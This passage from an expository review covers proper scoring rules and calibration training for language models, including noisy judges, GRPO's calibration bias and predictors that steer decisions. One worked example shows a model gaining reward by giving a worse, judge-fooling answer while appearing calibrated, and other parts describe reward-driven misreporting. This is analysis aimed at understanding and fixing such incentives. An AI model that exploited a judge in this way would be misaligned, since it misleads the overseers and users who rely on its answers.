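One reward that works is mu − m²/2, where m is the stated expected benefit and u is the benefit that the decision maker obtains. If the true expected benefit μ is positive, the expert does best by stating m = μ and earns μ²/2 on average. The expert therefore earns more by recommending a better action: 50 for an action worth 10, but 18 for one worth 6. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret all such rewards as shares in the project. In this example, the expert buys m shares that each pay u, and the price of each further share rises in proportion to the number already bought. The expert stops buying when the price reaches the expected value of a share, which reveals that value. If there are several experts, none should be able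 to profit when the project goes badly.

Hudson avoids the result of Othman and Sandholm by scoring two or more predictors against each other. Each predictor receives its own score minus the others' average. A predictor gains nothing by steering the decision towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict, because the others' scores rise too. The decision maker also judges each action by the most favourable prediction given for it. In the example, if one of two predictors gives A a 0.2 probability of success and the other honestly gives 0.5, the decision maker still takes A, and the first predictor loses 0.223 on average.

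Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and receives honest predictions about it. Hudson also proves that no other kind of score that treats outcomes alike achieves this. The predictors have no strict incentive to be honest about the actions not taken. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the same true probabilities.

Hudson's experiments used small networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained with an ordinary score learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their predictions became more accurate for the actions taken but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's benefit stopped growing early. Networks trained against copies of themselves did not learn to steer. Training on two different predictions from the same network also removed steering it had already learned,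 and did so faster than training in which its predictions did not affect the decision.

### Wrong and missing judgments

A human or another model often decides whether an answer is right. Suppose this judge errs in 10 percent of cases, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the answer is right with probability q, the judge accepts it with probability

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

A strictly proper reward based on the verdict elicits this probability. Under the Brier score, a model with a belief of 0.9 should report 0.82, and one that is certain should report 0.9. Anyone who knows the error rate can recover the belief by subtracting 0.1 from the report and dividing by 0.8.

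One can instead adjust the reward to correct for the judge's errors. If S is the intended reward, the adjusted reward is (0.9S(r, 1) − 0.1S(r, 0))/0.8 when the judge accepts the answer and (0.9S(r, 0) − 0.1S(r, 1))/0.8 when the judge rejects it. Averaged over the judge's errors, this equals S for the true outcome, so the best report is again 0.9.

Azrieli and colleagues show that such corrections exist when different true outcome distributions always lead to different observed ones. In their drug example, the regulator sees the true result of a trial 90 percent of the time and a coin flip otherwise. The noise makes the data less useful for estimating the success rate, but the regulator can elicit the same information from the company as it could without the noise. If the regulator instead saw the true result half the time and its opposite otherwise, every success rate would produce the same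 distribution of observations, so no reward could elicit anything.

The correction requires a wider range of payments. For a report of 1 in the judge example, the uncorrected Brier reward is 0 or −1, and the corrected one is 0.125 or −1.125. A limit on payments, such as a rule that the reporter can never lose money, can therefore make the correction impossible.

Errors that the model can predict but the developer cannot are harder to handle. Suppose the judge never errs on half the topics and errs 20 percent of the time on the others, for an average of 10 percent. A model that assigns probability 0.9 to a claim should report 0.9 if the topic is in the first half and 0.74 if it is in the second. A developer who knows only the average error rate would correct these reports to 1.0 and 0.8, when the model's belief is 0.9 in both cases.

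The problem is worse if the model can influence the judge's errors. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and the judge always assesses it correctly. Answer B is right with probability 0.4, but it is so plausible that the judge accepts it half the time when it is wrong, as well as whenever it is right. The judge therefore accepts B with probability 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The RLCR reward gives one point for an answer judged right, minus the squared error of the confidence, so the best average reward is 0.36 for A and 0.49 for B. To maximise its reward, the model should give B, the worse answer, with a confidence of 0.7. This is the probability that the judge accepts B, so the model may look perfectly calibrated in any test that uses the same judge.

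Some questions get no verdict. If the developer checks a random tenth of the reports and gives no reward for the rest, the best report stays the same, though the developer learns less from each report. Chen and colleagues compare their randomised decisions to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If every question has some chance of being graded, and the assistant divides the graded question's score by that chance, students have no reason to neglect the questions that are unlikely to be graded.

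If the chance of a check depends on the outcome, the best report shifts away from the reporter's belief. For example, investigators may confirm every fraud that occurred but clear only half of the innocent cases, leaving the rest open. If open cases earn no reward, someone who believes that fraud has probability 0.2 maximizes their expected reward under the Brier score by reporting 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3. Someone who knows the rates of checking can undo the shift.

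If the chance that an answer is checked depends on the confidence the model reports, the model can lose its incentive to report honestly. Suppose a developer checks only answers with a reported confidence above 0.5 and gives the others a reward of 0. The Brier reward is never positive, so any model that is not certain of its answer does best to report 0.5 or less. Dividing each reward by the chance of a check restores the incentive, but only if every report has some chance of being checked.

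None of these repairs works if nobody ever learns the outcome. A mechanism might instead compare the reports of several people whose information is related, an approach that Azrieli and colleagues distinguish from their own. Otherwise, one has to hope that honesty learned on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them.

### Reporters that do not maximise expected reward

People may care about risk as well as the average payment. Suppose someone receives 1 minus the Brier loss in dollars and has utility equal to the square root of that amount. If they believe the probability of rain is 0.7, their best report is about 0.65, because a report closer to one half makes the payments in the two cases more similar. Paying in chances of winning a fixed prize removes this incentive to misreport for anyone who maximises expected utility, since the only possible results are winning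 and not winning. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies the harder case where payments must stay within limits and the reporter has to pay to gather information.

Some people also give events weights that differ from the probabilities they believe, for instance by giving unlikely events too much weight. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that such a person reports these weights instead of their beliefs, but we can recover the beliefs if we know how the person turns probabilities into weights.

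The theorems assume that training pushes a model towards the highest expected reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models, does not. In GRPO, the model responds to the same question several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Responses with a positive result become more likely.

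The division causes the problem when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose an event has probability 0.7, all the reports in the group are close to 0.7, and the reward is logarithmic. Raising the report by a small amount d increases the reward by d/0.7 = 1.43d if the event happens and reduces it by d/0.3 = 3.33d if it does not. These changes cancel on average, since 0.7 × 1.43 = 0.3 × 3.33, so the model should stay at 0.7.

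However, rewards within the group also vary 3.33/1.43 times as much when the event does not happen, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large. The average push is proportional to 0.7 − 0.3 and points upwards. In general it is proportional to 2p − 1, as for the linear reward in the first section, whose best report is always one of the extremes. The same cancellation happens with the Brier score, for which Bereket and Leskovec's calculations show the same bias.

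They first tested this on simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability that the answer was yes. GRPO drove the reports to 0.99, the highest allowed value, whenever the true probability was above one half, and to 0.01 whenever it was below. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing the activity of a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The table shows calibration errors for GRPO, GRPO without the division, and two other common algorithms.

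| Algorithm | Simulated questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

All four had about the same accuracy, 75 percent on the simulated questions and 67 or 68 percent on the gene experiments. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem, and one who saw the calibration error might have blamed the score, even though it was strictly proper.

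The calculation assumes that all reports in a group are scored against the same outcome. When the model also chooses its answer, one group can contain both right and wrong answers, and the effect of the division is harder to predict. Dropping the division is safer in either case, because the algorithm then follows the expected reward up to a constant factor.

### Weak incentives near the best report

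Even an algorithm that has the right target may stop before reaching it, because small misreports reduce the expected reward very little. Under the Brier score, the reduction is the square of the error, so an error of 0.05 lowers the expected reward by 0.0025 and an error of 0.01 lowers it by 0.0001.

Chance easily hides such differences. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and we want to use outcomes to tell whether 0.70 or 0.75 is the better report. If we score both reports on the same outcomes, we need about 1,300 outcomes for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. If we score each report on separate outcomes, we need about 55,000 for each. Multiplying the reward by 100 does not help, because the noise grows by the same factor.

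More data per reward doesn't necessarily strengthen the incentive either. Azrieli and colleagues prove that, for rewards that vary continuously with the report, the expected payments to honest reporters determine how much any misreport lowers the expected payment. A regulator who observes ten patients instead of one therefore can't penalize a false success rate more heavily on average without also changing what honest companies earn.

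Because the incentive to report accurately is weak, a small reward that depends on the report alone can outweigh it. Suppose that besides the Brier reward, training gives a bonus of b times the stated confidence r, perhaps because users rate confident answers more highly. If the model's actual confidence is p, its expected reward is br − (r − p)² plus a constant, and its best report is p + b/2. With b = 0.1, the best report is 5 percentage points too high for every actual confidence up to 95%.

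When the right answers are known, developers can train on the score directly instead of sampling reports and rewarding them. The same report is optimal under both methods, but direct training avoids the variance that comes from sampling. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) uses direct training for a model that outputs a probability for each option, for instance to decide which office should handle a court letter. ConfTuner applies the same idea by averaging the Brier loss over all the confidences that a model might state. Neither method makes the score any steeper near the best report.

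### Belief or habit

A reward depends on what the model reports, not on how the model arrives at it. A model could learn to report a confidence of 0.7 on every question that looks like a certain type, without assessing its answer. If it is right 90 percent of the time on half of these questions and 50 percent on the other half, this habit is calibrated and has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. A model that can tell the two halves apart and reports 0.9 or 0.5 accordingly has an expected loss of 0.17. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model uses all the information it has, but the habit already scores fairly well, and training may stop there.

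Bereket and Leskovec caution that although their models' predictions are well calibrated, the text that precedes them does not necessarily contain rigorous reasoning about uncertainty.

One can also compare the stated confidence with other signals from the model. In Epstein and colleagues' test, the intervals GPT-4o-mini stated contained the answer less often than intervals computed from its own answer probabilities, so its statements left out some of the information in those probabilities. But such signals are not a reliable standard either, since Wu and colleagues' critic was better calibrated than the stated confidence on mathematics but worse on factual questions.

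Results on new tasks suggest that the RLCR model's confidence reflects a mixture of belief and habit. If nearly all of its calibration error was underconfidence on CommonsenseQA and overconfidence on SimpleQA, its average confidence was about 0.61 on the first dataset and 0.46 on the second. Confidence would then have fallen with accuracy, but by only about 15 points, while accuracy fell by 79, from 91 to 12 percent. We would expect this if much of the model's confidence came from habits formed on the training questions.

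Another test is to reword the question, since someone with a settled view of a case would reach the same verdict however the question is worded. Antunes and colleagues cite an independent comparison that included Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities. Swapping which description was labelled "yes" and which "no" changed about half of Jev's answers. Antunes and colleagues built their own model to encode each option independently and in no fixed order, so reordering the options cannot change any option's probability. This removes one source of inconsistency, but a consistent answer can still be a habit rather than a settled view.

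There is also evidence that training teaches models something about their own accuracy, and not only a way of writing numbers. ConfTuner's training on percentages carried over to reports of "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, a form the training had never rewarded. A habit tied to particular numbers would not explain this.
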